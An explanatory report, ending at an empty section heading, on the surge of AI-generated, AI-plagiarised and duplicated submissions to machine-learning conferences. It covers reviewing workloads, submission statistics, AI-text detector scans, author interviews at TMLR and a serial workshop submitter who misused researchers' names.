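# AI-generated and AI-plagiarised papers in peer review at machine-learning conferences

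## How does peer review at machine-learning conferences work, and what is an AI-plagiarised paper?

In peer review, specialists judge research before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, the field behind systems such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, the reviewers are mostly other authors, who work unpaid and mainly for conferences. Since 2025 they have reported a growing number of submissions produced mostly by language models (AI systems that generate text). Some of these restate other people's work without credit.

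Most sciences treat a selective journal as the proper place to publish a finding. Ehud Reiter, who works on natural-language processing (computer methods for human language), suggests in the blog post *what is the purpose of acl conferences* (2026) that anyone who wants a guarantee of high scientific quality should look to such journals. In machine learning, prestige comes from publishing at leading conferences. Hiring committees, funders and promotion panels read an acceptance at one as evidence that the work is good, as Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) point out in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. A conference also decides on a fixed date, about three months after submission. Acceptance is scarce, with NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reporting a rate of 24.52% for that year. Researchers therefore have strong career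 reasons to submit often.

The three largest general venues are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). AAAI's annual conference covers artificial intelligence more broadly, and COLM (the Conference on Language Modeling) covers only language models. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) cover work on human language and share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors submit a paper to ARR in one of its cycles, receive reviews, and then commit the reviewed paper to a conference. TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) is a journal with no annual deadline, and by default it assigns each reviewer at most six papers a year.

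Workshops are smaller meetings on a single topic, held alongside the big conferences. Volunteers run them, usually send each paper to three reviewers, and accept a much higher share of papers than the main conference does. Workshops can still publish important work. Reiter notes that one of the papers that won ACL's 2026 award for lasting influence first appeared in a student workshop.

### One paper's path to a decision

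ICLR 2027 is a convenient example because the conference publishes its timetable and most of the reviewing is public. Authors registered an abstract by September 11, 2026, and by September 16 uploaded the full paper to OpenReview, the website that hosts the process. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not see each other's names.

Organisers first check for faults that don't take an expert to spot. ICLR desk-rejects any paper that reveals its authors or has more than nine pages of main text, meaning that it rejects the paper without full review. ACL Rolling Review also checks for papers that are outside its scope, lack a limitations section, are under review elsewhere, or closely resemble other submissions. Apart from the search for duplicates, these checks concern a paper's form, which a language model can easily get right.

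The conference then assigns papers to reviewers. Software scores how well each reviewer's expertise matches each paper, reviewers bid on abstracts that interest them, and area chairs (senior volunteers who each oversee a batch of papers) suggest names. The matches are imperfect, and ARR warns reviewers that they will sometimes receive papers slightly outside their subfield. At ICLR 2027, most papers had three reviews by early November. In the two years before 2026, most had four, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025).

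ARR asks each reviewer to read a paper at least twice. On the first reading, the reviewer skims for the question and the method, leaving the results aside so that hindsight does not make them look obvious. On the second, the reviewer checks the evidence, looking at technical soundness, proofs, argument and novelty. The reviewer should search for related work only after drafting the review, so the search most likely to turn up a plagiarised source comes last. The reviewer should never search for a public copy of the paper itself, since that could reveal who wrote it.

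Reviewers also take much of a paper on trust. ICML's *LLM Policy* requires them to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes that ICLR does not re-run the benchmark experiments that authors submit. A reviewer can ask whether a table of results is plausible and supports the claim, but it is much harder to tell from the paper whether anyone ran the experiment.

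ICLR released its reviews on October 29. Authors then had until November 11 to reply and revise their papers, while anyone logged in to OpenReview could comment under their own name. Replies sometimes change scores. Among ICLR 2025 papers that reached a decision, Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. After the reply period, the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper in private. The area chair then recommends a decision based on the reviews and the reply. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, and the program chairs set the rules, run the selection and are responsible for the outcome. ICLR scheduled December 9 for notifying authors of its decisions.

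How a paper is handled depends a lot on its area chair. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 area chairs in August and September 2023 for *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* and found no common practice. Some argued actively for papers they thought promising, while others deferred to the reviewers' consensus. Many said chasing reviewers was the hardest part of the job. ARR tells reviewers who suspect plagiarism to alert the area chair and senior area chair, who can help bring the case to an ethics committee. A lone reviewer's suspicion is therefore presumably more likely to be pursued by some area chairs than by others.

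### Who pays for the hours

Reviewers, area chairs and workshop organisers treat this work as part of a research job and get no separate pay for it. Any rewards are small. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues promised free registration to the top quarter of reviewers.

Estimates of how long a review takes vary widely, and most come from outside the large machine-learning conferences. In the most closely related survey, from 2021, reviewers for ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, reported spending an average of three hours. Arbuzov and colleagues also assume three hours, but assume two in a companion paper, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Estimates for journals are higher. *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* (2025) cites a 2011 survey across disciplines, with a median of five hours and a mean of nine, and a 2023 estimate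 of four hours. ARR gives no estimate and advises reviewers to time themselves.

Two to five hours seems a fair range for an ordinary conference review. Three reviews then take six to fifteen hours of expert time per paper, not counting the area chair's work. At three hours each, the 125,048 reviews that ICLR 2027 had collected by early November would have taken about 188 working years.

The supply of reviewers fell behind the number of submissions well before language models could write a paper. *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process* (2019) recorded one-year rises in submissions of 47% at ICML, 50% at NeurIPS and almost 100% at ICLR, and warned of the strain on experienced reviewers. Conferences have responded mainly with reciprocal reviewing, which requires authors who want a paper reviewed to review other people's. The reasoning is that a paper needs three or four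 reviews, so its authors should supply about as many.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) introduced a reviewing requirement in April 2024, and its *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* (2025) credits the requirement with significantly enlarging the reviewer pool. NeurIPS required every 2025 submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. At ICLR 2027, at least one qualified author per paper must register to review three others, and anyone named on three or more papers must review six. The rules carry penalties because people who are required to review do not always review well. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, an author who neglects the duty can lose every paper that lists them as an author. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers in 2025 because their authors had reviewed irresponsibly, according to ARR's *Changes to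 reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*.

However, ICLR exempts a paper from reciprocal reviewing if none of its authors has had a paper accepted at one of a list of established venues. ICLR's program chairs reported in September 2026 that about a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no reciprocal reviewer. Many of these come from honest newcomers, whom the exemption is meant to welcome. But it also lets someone with no publication record submit a machine-written paper and receive three reviews without reviewing anything in return.

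### Four kinds of paper

Using a language model on a paper is common and often harmless; many researchers who write in a second language use one to correct their prose. The important questions are who did the thinking, who checked the result, and whose work it was. To distinguish the kinds of use, suppose that in 2023 a group publishes a method for shrinking a language model. The method runs a thousand sentences through the model, measures how much the output of each internal component varies, and deletes the 20% of components whose output varies least.

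An *AI-assisted paper* is one whose authors used a language model but directed and checked the work themselves. For example, a doctoral student doubts the 2023 result and designs a test of it on Swahili text. She has Claude write the plotting code and tidy her English, then checks the code, the numbers and every reference.

In an *AI-generated paper*, most of the text, and sometimes most of the ideas and experiments, comes from a language model. For example, a submitter might ask a model for a paper on shrinking language models, have nine pages with a method, a results table and a bibliography by evening, and upload them after skimming only the abstract. The submitter does not know whether the paper is correct or original.

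It becomes an *AI-plagiarised paper* if the model has restated another work's method or findings without credit. Suppose the method in those nine pages is the 2023 method under a new name. The original measured "output variance", and the new paper measures "activation constancy", which is the same quantity with the sign reversed. The new paper deletes the most constant fifth of the components, so it deletes the same components as the original. Its bibliography omits the 2023 paper. The paper is plagiarised even if the submitter has never heard of the earlier work, though that would affect how much they are to blame.

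*Paraphrased duplicates* are reworded versions of one paper that the same authors submit as separate works. For example, a group might finish one study, have a model rewrite it twice, rename the algorithm each time and submit all three versions with identical results. Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026) call these "obfuscated duplicates" in *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*. As organisers of AAAI-26, they often saw identical results under different algorithm names. They distinguish these duplicates from "alternative universe" pairs, in which the same authors submit two slightly different solutions to one problem and the later paper ignores the earlier one, and from "salami" slices, which are overlapping portions of one project.

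People have a motive to submit duplicates because acceptance depends partly on which reviewers a paper draws, and each version gets another chance. If every version had an independent 24.5% chance, three would give a 57% chance that at least one got in. The real gain is smaller because reviewers of the same content tend to agree somewhat, but the extra versions take almost no effort to produce.

An AI-assisted paper and an AI-generated one can look identical, since they differ in what the authors did before uploading. A reviewer has to know or find the earlier paper to recognise plagiarism. A reviewer who receives one paraphrased duplicate will probably never see the others, so the organisers, who have all the submissions, can catch duplicates more easily.

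### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Until recently, a paper took months to write but only hours to review. The time needed to write one limited the number of papers, and reviewers could infer that somebody had thought the work worth months of effort. A language model can now draft a complete paper in hours and, according to Wagstaff and colleagues, produce an alternative version of an existing one in seconds.

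Checking papers has not become easier at the same rate as producing them. ICLR's program chairs observe that the correctness of a paper's claims is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify. They also describe "paper-shaped objects" from users who cannot understand or verify the main claims themselves, so reviewers are the first to do so. The six to fifteen hours estimated above cover three careful readings. A reviewer who also re-ran an experiment, or traced a disguised method to its source, could easily spend a day or more on one paper.

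AAAI's rules illustrate the imbalance. Three people had to inspect two non-identical papers and agree that they were duplicates before the conference could reject them. The organisers ran out of time to examine every suspicious pair and believe that many more violations went through. Rejecting a paper also does not recover the time spent reviewing it. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* estimates that three-quarters of reviewers' hours at NeurIPS 2026 went to papers the conference rejected. Researchers can send a rejected paper to the next venue, where new reviewers start again.

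Machine-made papers are not new. In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that assembled random computer-science papers from a fixed grammar, and got one into a conference. Other people's misuse of the program eventually led to 122 retractions. The newsletter writer msukhareva, in *How One Oxford Student Used AI to Commit Academic Misconduct*, argues that the difference now is the quantity. The papers are also harder to recognise. A specialist could tell from one page that SCIgen's output was nonsense, but a language model's paper can be coherent throughout, and its method may even work, perhaps because it comes from someone else's published paper.

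## How fast are submissions growing, and how many are written by AI?

Submissions to the large machine-learning conferences are growing by 40% a year or more. ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026, up 68% from 11,603 for 2025, according to its official fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). NeurIPS grew by 42%, from 21,575 papers in 2025 to 30,709 in 2026, according to totals that Arbuzov and colleagues collected. ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*), more than double the 2025 number according to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, a summary of a *Nature* article. AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors, about twice the previous year's submissions (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

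TMLR has no annual deadline, so its submissions can show when growth sped up more precisely than yearly conference totals can. TMLR took about 60 days to collect 500 submissions in late 2025 and 19 days by June 2026, a rise from about 8 papers a day to 26 in little more than half a year.

Submissions are also growing outside peer review. Researchers posted about 9,900 papers to the public repository arXiv in September 2016 and about 40,400 in September 2026, according to *No. 028* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter that summarises arXiv's own announcement. arXiv's AI category grew about sixfold in the last two years of that period.

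### How many papers did ICLR 2027 receive?

Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 in a social-media post on October 8, and *Nature* reported at around the same time that the total looked set to exceed that. ICLR had posted no official total on its blog by November 24. It released the figures for ICLR 2026 only at the end of March 2026, after selection was over.

Arbuzov and colleagues use the best substitute, a count of the papers on OpenReview on November 6. It includes 40,458 papers with public ratings, 1,682 that ICLR had desk-rejected and 492 that authors had withdrawn. The total is 42,632, about 17,000 fewer than 60,000.

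The larger figure most likely counts registered abstracts, since some people register an abstract but never upload the full paper. An early cull might also have removed papers from public view. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that ICLR defended some culling as necessary after an "influx of poorly written AI-generated" work. But the public count includes only 1,682 desk rejections, so a cull would explain the gap only if thousands of rejected papers were missing from that count.

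Hiemstra's post included a screenshot in which the researcher Denny Zhou wrote that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all earlier years combined. The description of the screenshot gives 55,972 as the number for 2026, but that is nearly three times the official figure, so it is presumably the running total since 2013. If so, Zhou's statement would be true of the 60,000 registrations but not of the 42,632 papers. For now, about 42,600 is the safer number for ICLR 2027. Even that is more than double the year before, despite new limits on how many papers an author could submit.

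### The reviewing load

ICLR counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for 2026, an average of 3.9 per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. At 3.9 reviews per submission, 60,000 papers would need about 234,000 reviews, or 13 from each of those reviewers. If each review takes three hours, a reviewer's workload would rise from about 13 hours to 39.

The actual load was lower because fewer papers went to review and each got fewer reviews. By November 6, ICLR 2027 had collected 3.09 reviews per paper, or 6.9 per reviewer if it had the same number of reviewers as in 2026. To hold the load at 4.2 reviews per reviewer, ICLR would have needed about 29,700 reviewers, about 11,600 more than in 2026.

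Recent recruiting has not been on that scale. According to ICLR's fact sheet, the number of reviewers increased by 18% from 2025 to 2026, while submissions increased by 68%. Area chairs roughly doubled, from 823 to 1,634. The fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers for 2026, whereas ICLR's retrospective on the 2026 process counts them differently and lists 18,054.

AAAI tripled its program committee, which carries out and oversees the reviewing, to 28,000 members while submissions doubled, so a conference can recruit enough people. Experienced reviewers are harder to find. Verma notes that early-career researchers already do much of the reviewing, and ICLR warns that people at the very start of their careers may miss common mistakes in experimental design or be unable to judge whether a finding is new. A conference that grows its reviewer pool this fast is probably adding mostly people who have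 read less of the older literature and so are less likely to recognise an old method under a new name.

### How much of the text is AI-written?

The best published comparison comes from the chairs of NeurIPS's position paper track, which takes papers that argue for a view. They used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that splits a document into passages of roughly 250 to 350 words and classifies each one. A paper's Pangram score is the percentage of passages classified as AI-generated, so a paper can score 100% even if its author wrote some of the words.

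NeurIPS (2026) compared the position papers with samples from its track on datasets and ways of evaluating models, and with papers accepted at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The FAccT papers from 2022, which predate ChatGPT, served as a control.

| Venue and year | Papers scanned | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
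| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 (accepted papers) | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 (accepted papers) | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Of the two NeurIPS tracks, the datasets track is a better guide to other papers. Position papers need no experiments, so they are unusually easy to produce with a language model, and their high scores may not be typical of other papers. Dataset papers usually do report experiments, and the share scoring at least 50% still rose nearly eightfold in one year. In 2026 the position-paper track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes, yet seven in ten submissions scored 50% or more.

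The 50% column is also the most reliable, because it changed least when the chairs cut the passages to about 100 words. The share of 2026 position papers scoring at least 50% fell from 70.5% to 62.3%, while the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7% and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to about 2%. A fair summary of the table is therefore that most of the papers contained a lot of AI-written text, not that more than a quarter were entirely AI-written.

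The available figures for a main conference track are older. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes Pangram's own scan of about 19,000 ICLR 2026 submissions. Pangram found that 61% were mostly human-written, 9% had more than half AI text, and "several hundred" were fully AI-generated. ICLR had removed some such papers before the scan, so the true numbers were somewhat higher.

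The NeurIPS chairs cite a finding that 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Pangram published its scan in November 2025, before ICLR had accepted any papers, so the chairs are either describing a different scan or misdescribing this one. If the 1% refers to submissions, it would be about 190 papers, which is a little below "several hundred" but of the same order of magnitude.

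Those ICLR papers date from September 2025 or earlier, so the 9% figure is far out of date if main-track papers have since changed as the datasets papers did.

None of these scores measures whether anybody directed or checked the work. A researcher who ran every experiment and had Claude draft the text from her notes could score 100%, while someone who had a model invent the method and results could score zero by rewriting the text in his own words.

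### Papers with no reviewer among their authors

ICLR has also published evidence that does not depend on a detector. It tracked the roughly 20% of its 2026 submissions that had no reciprocal reviewer. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Of the whole group, about 15% had a single author, and about 40% had authors who had also submitted other papers with no reciprocal reviewer.

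Those rates imply that ICLR accepted about 31% of the papers with a committee member among the authors and about 16% of the fully reviewed papers without one. The second group would then have supplied around 460 papers, or one in twelve of those accepted. ICLR says that many of them were excellent, but also that many papers in the group clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content. It doesn't say how many papers had such content.

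The figures are rough. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 is about 980 papers, but ICLR's retrospective lists only 779 desk rejections in the whole conference. The two posts may use different totals, since the retrospective counts only submissions in a valid format. ICLR identified the group by comparing author lists with the final committee list, so a paper by a well-qualified researcher who did not review that year could count as having no reviewer among its authors.

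ICLR says that venues across the field attribute much of the recent rise in submissions to papers with no committee member among the authors. ICLR 2026 received about 3,900 such papers, and its total submissions rose by 7,922, so these papers explain at most half of the increase, even if there were none in 2025. ICLR expected many more of them in 2027, so they could account for a larger share of the growth then.

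### How much of the growth is due to AI?

ICLR received 490 submissions in 2017, 1,013 in 2018 and 7,304 in 2024, according to the unofficial totals in Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*. Submissions grew by about 39% a year from 2018 to 2024. News coverage in *Science* ties the surge to AI, and the timing makes that plausible, but growth was already straining reviewers by 2019, before any model could draft a paper.

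Evidence that AI raised submissions has to show a departure from that earlier growth. Arbuzov and colleagues provide the most useful series, which counts the papers that reviewers rated.

| ICLR | Rated papers | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 44% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 65% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 115% |

They estimate that if submissions had kept growing at the 2023 to 2025 rate of about 54% a year, there would be roughly 26,400 papers for 2027. The total is about 14,000 higher, so more than a third of the papers are above the trend. They add that they "cannot say why the jump came" and that their data don't test the usual explanation, that AI makes writing easier.

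The size of the excess depends heavily on the baseline. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI may already have been lifting the trend that Arbuzov and colleagues extend. If submissions had instead grown from their 2024 level at 39% a year, the slower rate of 2018 to 2024, they would have reached about 18,700 by 2027, and the excess would be nearly 22,000 papers, more than half of the total. Both excess figures show how far 2027 submissions exceed reasonable guesses about what would have happened otherwise, not how many papers AI produced.

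The timing is better evidence, because a slow expansion of the field would not produce such sharp changes at several venues at once. Submissions to ICLR 2026 were only slightly above the 54% trend, so the sharp rise above it came between September 2025 and September 2026. The rate of submissions to TMLR tripled within the same twelve months, and the share of AI-heavy papers in the NeurIPS datasets track jumped between the 2025 and 2026 conferences.

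The text scans also help estimate how much AI contributed to the growth in ICLR submissions in 2026. If 9% of submissions were more than half AI text, that is about 1,760 papers. They account for at most about a fifth of the growth, since submissions would still have risen by 53% without them. The 61% that were mostly human-written come to about 11,900 papers, close to the total for 2025, so papers with a noticeable amount of AI text could account for nearly all of the growth. The actual share depends on how many of these papers their authors would have written without AI, which the scans don't measure.

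The shift is more pronounced in the NeurIPS position track. If the 536 papers scanned for 2025 were all of that year's submissions, then from 2025 to 2026 the number scoring below 50% fell from about 380 to 290, while the number scoring above 50% rose from about 150 to 680. The fall suggests that some people who would have written their own paper in 2025 had a model write it in 2026, which would raise the AI share without adding to the total number of submissions.

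Other causes also contribute to the growth. Reiter suspects that much of the rise at ACL Rolling Review comes from people who need a set number of papers to start or finish a doctorate, get a job or win promotion. That pressure is older than language models, so it can't explain a sudden break in the trend on its own, but it does explain why people would adopt an easier way of writing papers once it was available. ICLR describes publication pressure and AI as working together, and says that both established researchers and newcomers feel pushed to use AI to publish more.

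More research funding seems a weaker explanation for the growth in submissions. Government research budgets in OECD countries grew by only 0.6% in 2023 and 0.5% in 2024, according to Schöning's *What Happens When CHI Reaches 30,000 Submissions in 2030?*, which is about CHI, a conference on how people use computers. But those budgets cover every science and leave out spending by the companies that pay for much of machine learning.

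Resubmission makes any rise larger. ICLR 2026 rejected 8,408 papers after review and desk-rejected 779, and authors withdrew another 5,042. That left about 14,200 papers looking for another venue, about as many as the whole excess over trend in 2027. Suppose that researchers write *N* new papers per round, that conferences accept a share *a* of everything submitted, and that authors resubmit a share *r* of what fails. Once the numbers settle, total submissions *S* satisfy

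$$S = N + r(1-a)S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = \frac{N}{1 - r(1-a)}.$$

ICLR accepts 27% of submissions. Assuming half of the rest are resubmitted, total submissions (*S*) are about 1.6 times the number of new papers (*N*), so each additional new paper eventually produces about 1.6 submissions. Steady resubmission was already part of the earlier trend, so resubmission could have caused the break from that trend by itself only if it had become much more common in a single year.

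The remaining possibility is that AI caused much of the jump, but largely by helping researchers finish real work faster. According to Briefly's summary, a study in *Science* linked adopting language models to a rise in output of as much as 89.3% per researcher. That is the top of a range, so the typical gain was smaller. Still, if most active researchers adopted the tools within a year or so, even half that gain would add thousands of AI-assisted papers to a conference like ICLR. Those papers might be sound, but they would still add to reviewers' workload.

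## What do reviewers and organisers say they are receiving?

Detector scores are based on a paper's wording and don't measure the quality of the work. Reviewers and chairs have written about that quality in blog posts, mailing lists and conference announcements. Some complain that they cannot find a claim in the prose, others that authors cannot explain their own notation.

### Fluent text with no clear claim

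In March 2026 Stephanie Balzer wrote to the Types Forum, a mailing list for programming-language researchers, about papers that conferences had assigned her to review. Milano (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, reproduces the message in a reply. Balzer described papers that were "generally well written, although meaningless". She said that the individual words had meaning, though some came from the wrong topic, and that the papers included the formal rules and proof sketches usual in the field, but the parts did not fit together. She said she had no proof that a language model had written them, though it seemed obvious.

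Chairs in machine learning report much the same experience as those in the neighbouring field of programming languages. *An analysis of AI-generated content* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) discusses the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026, which covers research on how neural networks work internally. Although the chairs are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. To remove the worst papers before review, one chair read every paper that automated checks had flagged. The chairs desk-rejected 59 of 801 submissions, only for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious invented references. Similar papers still reached reviewers, who frequently complained about them.

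The chairs wanted to publish some of the abstracts as examples, but nearly all the authors they asked refused, so outsiders can't check whether the abstracts were empty or only badly written. Most of them seem unlikely to have confused the chairs because they covered an unfamiliar part of the field, since the chairs read hundreds of abstracts on their own subject and found this edition quite different from the first two.

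In August 2026, TMLR's editors made clear communication an explicit condition of acceptance. They explained that current AI writing is often roundabout, full of jargon and hard to read, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

Meaningless papers take longer to reject when they are fluently written. Balzer points out that even when a paper is plainly meaningless, a reviewer needs time to make sure and to justify the verdict. Proof sketches presumably add to that time, because the reviewer has to establish that the steps don't follow from one another. Balzer also worries that a reviewer in a hurry might skip that work and accept the paper.

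### Trivial questions and unsupported claims

Some submissions are intelligible but not worth reading. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2026 called two of four assigned papers "complete AI slop", using a common insult for low-effort machine output. The reviewer complained that the papers studied "homework-level problems" at great length and conveyed little.

Such a paper may contain no errors, so a reviewer who wants to reject it has to argue that the question was not worth asking. That is partly a matter of taste, and some venues give the argument little weight. TMLR, for example, judges whether the evidence supports the claims and does not reject papers for lack of novelty, so a correct paper on an uninteresting question is harder to reject there.

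Unsupported claims are a more objective fault. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, found several when he interviewed authors about their submissions. One author could not show him where the paper presented or supported several of the main results stated in its abstract.

Another author, explaining the analysis in a different paper, unwittingly described p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. For example, a researcher who tries 20 independent analyses on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. If the paper reports only that result, the experiment looks sound to a reviewer. P-hacking is much older than language models, but someone who has a model choose and run the analyses may never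 learn how many it tried.

### Several versions of one study

Accounts of paraphrased duplicates come mainly from organisers, who can see all the versions. Besides the AAAI-26 organisers, ICLR's 2026 chairs reported "possible cases" of authors submitting several slightly different variants of one paper without citing the others. The chairs promised severe consequences. They added that authors do not always use a language model for this, though a model makes it easier.

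A large number of submissions from one person is weaker evidence. TMLR's editors have seen someone submit five papers in a day, and one person was first author of six submissions to the interpretability workshop. It is doubtful that anyone could do that many papers carefully, but they could still be separate studies.

### Authors who cannot explain their papers

Shah's interviews are the most direct evidence about whether authors know what they have submitted. TMLR published his account of them in September 2026, and 机器之心 retells it. During two weeks as the editor on duty, he informally picked ten papers that were awaiting desk rejection. He wrote to their authors that an editor would like to talk with them to understand the paper better before sending it out for review.

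One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy to talk, and one made an appointment and did not turn up. Shah met the people who wrote the other seven papers. They included undergraduates, graduate students, university teachers and independent researchers. Most of the papers had a single author. He asked basic questions about the problem each paper addressed, its notation and its claimed results, and harder ones about particular formulas, theoretical results and choices in the experiments.

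| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Author answered everything | 1 |
| Author explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Author could not answer basic questions | 3 |
| No interview took place | 3 |

Each of the three papers in the third row had a single author. Shah thought two of those authors had almost no real understanding of their papers. The third was the one who could not find the results promised in the abstract. The author who answered everything had still made a serious mistake in one of the main claims, and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. TMLR rejected all ten papers and invited only that author to submit a corrected version.

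Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed answers, and Pangram classified both emails as 100% AI. The emails are weaker evidence than the failed interviews, because someone who struggles with spoken English might also have a model write up answers they do know.

Shah asks that authors be able to answer for work that carries their names. He does not object to AI as such. He used a language model himself to get through the papers in time, and says it taught him some unfamiliar concepts.

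Shah's sample was small and came from papers the editors already meant to reject, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for TMLR as a whole, let alone for a conference. But such papers are no longer a small share of submissions. TMLR now desk-rejects about 53% of its submissions, up from about 6% in 2023.

There was also no comparison group of authors known to have done their own work, and such authors forget things too. A later experiment by Justin Payan, Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shah helps fill this gap. Their system, greCAPTCHA, writes questions from a paper's text and the author's statement of what they contributed, and the author answers under supervision. They tested 31 researchers, each on one of their own papers and one they had not written.

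A randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions were nearly useless because participants could search the PDF for the answers. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper from beginning to end before the test and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. Doing the research evidently gives people knowledge that they don't get from a model's quick explanation.

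But the lowest error rate the team reported was about 20%, so the test might misjudge one genuine author in five. Some participants objected that a co-author had handled the part they were asked about. The greCAPTCHA result is a good reason not to read much into the three authors who stumbled over technical details. It is a weaker reason to excuse the three who failed on basics, because Shah asked them things like what a symbol stood for, and they had no co-authors to defer to.

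An author who can't explain a paper may still have submitted it in good faith. Milano, replying to Balzer, describes meeting "an enterprising undergraduate student or two" who had turned an idea into a full paper with little supervision. They had noticed that papers in the field contain a dense block of symbols, so they generated one for their own, though they couldn't really read the symbols in either. They were not trying to inflate a publication record.

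Milano suggests sending such authors a standard reply instead of a full review, even at the risk of missing a good idea in the text. The reply, lightly adapted to each paper, would explain why unnecessary formalism is a fault and recommend proof-checking software. This seems a sensible trade-off, since it gives a sincere beginner something to learn from and takes the reviewer much less work than a detailed response.

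### A serial workshop submitter

In 2026 Ivan Habernal, a professor at Ruhr University Bochum, complained on LinkedIn about someone who kept submitting papers to workshops. Habernal organises PrivateNLP, a workshop on privacy in language technology held alongside the ACL conference. Many other researchers replied with their own experiences of the same person, and the newsletter writer msukhareva then investigated. The account below comes from that one commentator's investigation, not from a university or conference inquiry.

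The submitter was a master's student at Oxford. The student's Google Scholar profile, since deleted, listed dozens of papers, and the workshop submissions covered remote sensing, farming, video generation, African languages and fact-checking. msukhareva found the submissions full of invented references, nonexistent tests, serious methodological flaws and nonsense. Habernal called the behaviour "particularly outrageous" because workshop organisers and reviewers are volunteers. If two dozen of the papers each received three reviews of three hours, reviewing them took 216 hours. The true figure could be much lower, because many of the papers were only preprints and some workshops accept a short abstract.

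The clearest misconduct was the use of researchers' names without their consent. A materials scientist in Japan confirmed that one paper listed him as a co-author without his knowledge. He discovered the listing while submitting his own manuscript to arXiv, and arXiv staff then removed the paper that named him. The student admitted using the name of a second researcher, at Harvard Medical School, without consent. The student's online profile also described a project guided by a third researcher, an expert on pharmaceuticals, who had never heard of the student.

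Reviewers would not have seen these names under double-blind review, so a famous co-author is unlikely to have swayed them. The names would have been more useful on preprints and on a CV, where they make a beginner look like an established researcher. A prestigious affiliation has the same effect. Several papers listed the student's affiliation as Harvard Medical School, which told msukhareva that it had no record of the student in any role. The student's online profiles also listed other American universities, but the investigation quotes no reply from them.

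Some of the work was real. msukhareva picked out three papers that looked competent, and collaborators vouched for each:

- A professor of medical imaging said that one paper came out of a remote internship with his group and used real data from his laboratory, which he and a colleague had checked. The workshop had rejected it, and the two co-authors have since withdrawn it. He noted that his answer did not rule out misconduct elsewhere.
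- A co-author of the second paper said that it resulted from a summer internship, for which his group had chosen the student over other candidates. He described the student as engaged and proactive.
- The professor who supervised the third called it a legitimate collaboration, which began when the student met one of his doctoral students at a hackathon.

The student apologised, took responsibility for the misuse of the researcher's name, and said they had withdrawn all the work. The student admitted using AI only to draft papers and, in a "few early cases", for citations. msukhareva leaves readers to judge whether that is true. The content of the papers gives some reason for doubt, but the investigation does not establish how the student produced each one.

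The student's college confirmed the enrolment and declined to comment on the content of the submissions. Its replies focused on whether the papers were really AI-generated and whether the workshops had forbidden AI-generated papers. "You don't need GenAI to produce nonsense," its senior tutor wrote. However, the college called adding an unrelated person's name to a paper "obviously completely unacceptable behaviour".

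The tutor's point is partly fair, since most workshops do not prohibit AI and nobody can prove from the text alone that a model wrote it. msukhareva answers that dozens of bad papers deserve a different response from one. That seems right even if the student broke no workshop's AI rules, because the reviewers lost the same hours either way. But it supports limiting or penalising careless submissions in general. A college that wanted to discipline someone would find the names and the affiliation much easier to prove.

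### How common are such papers?

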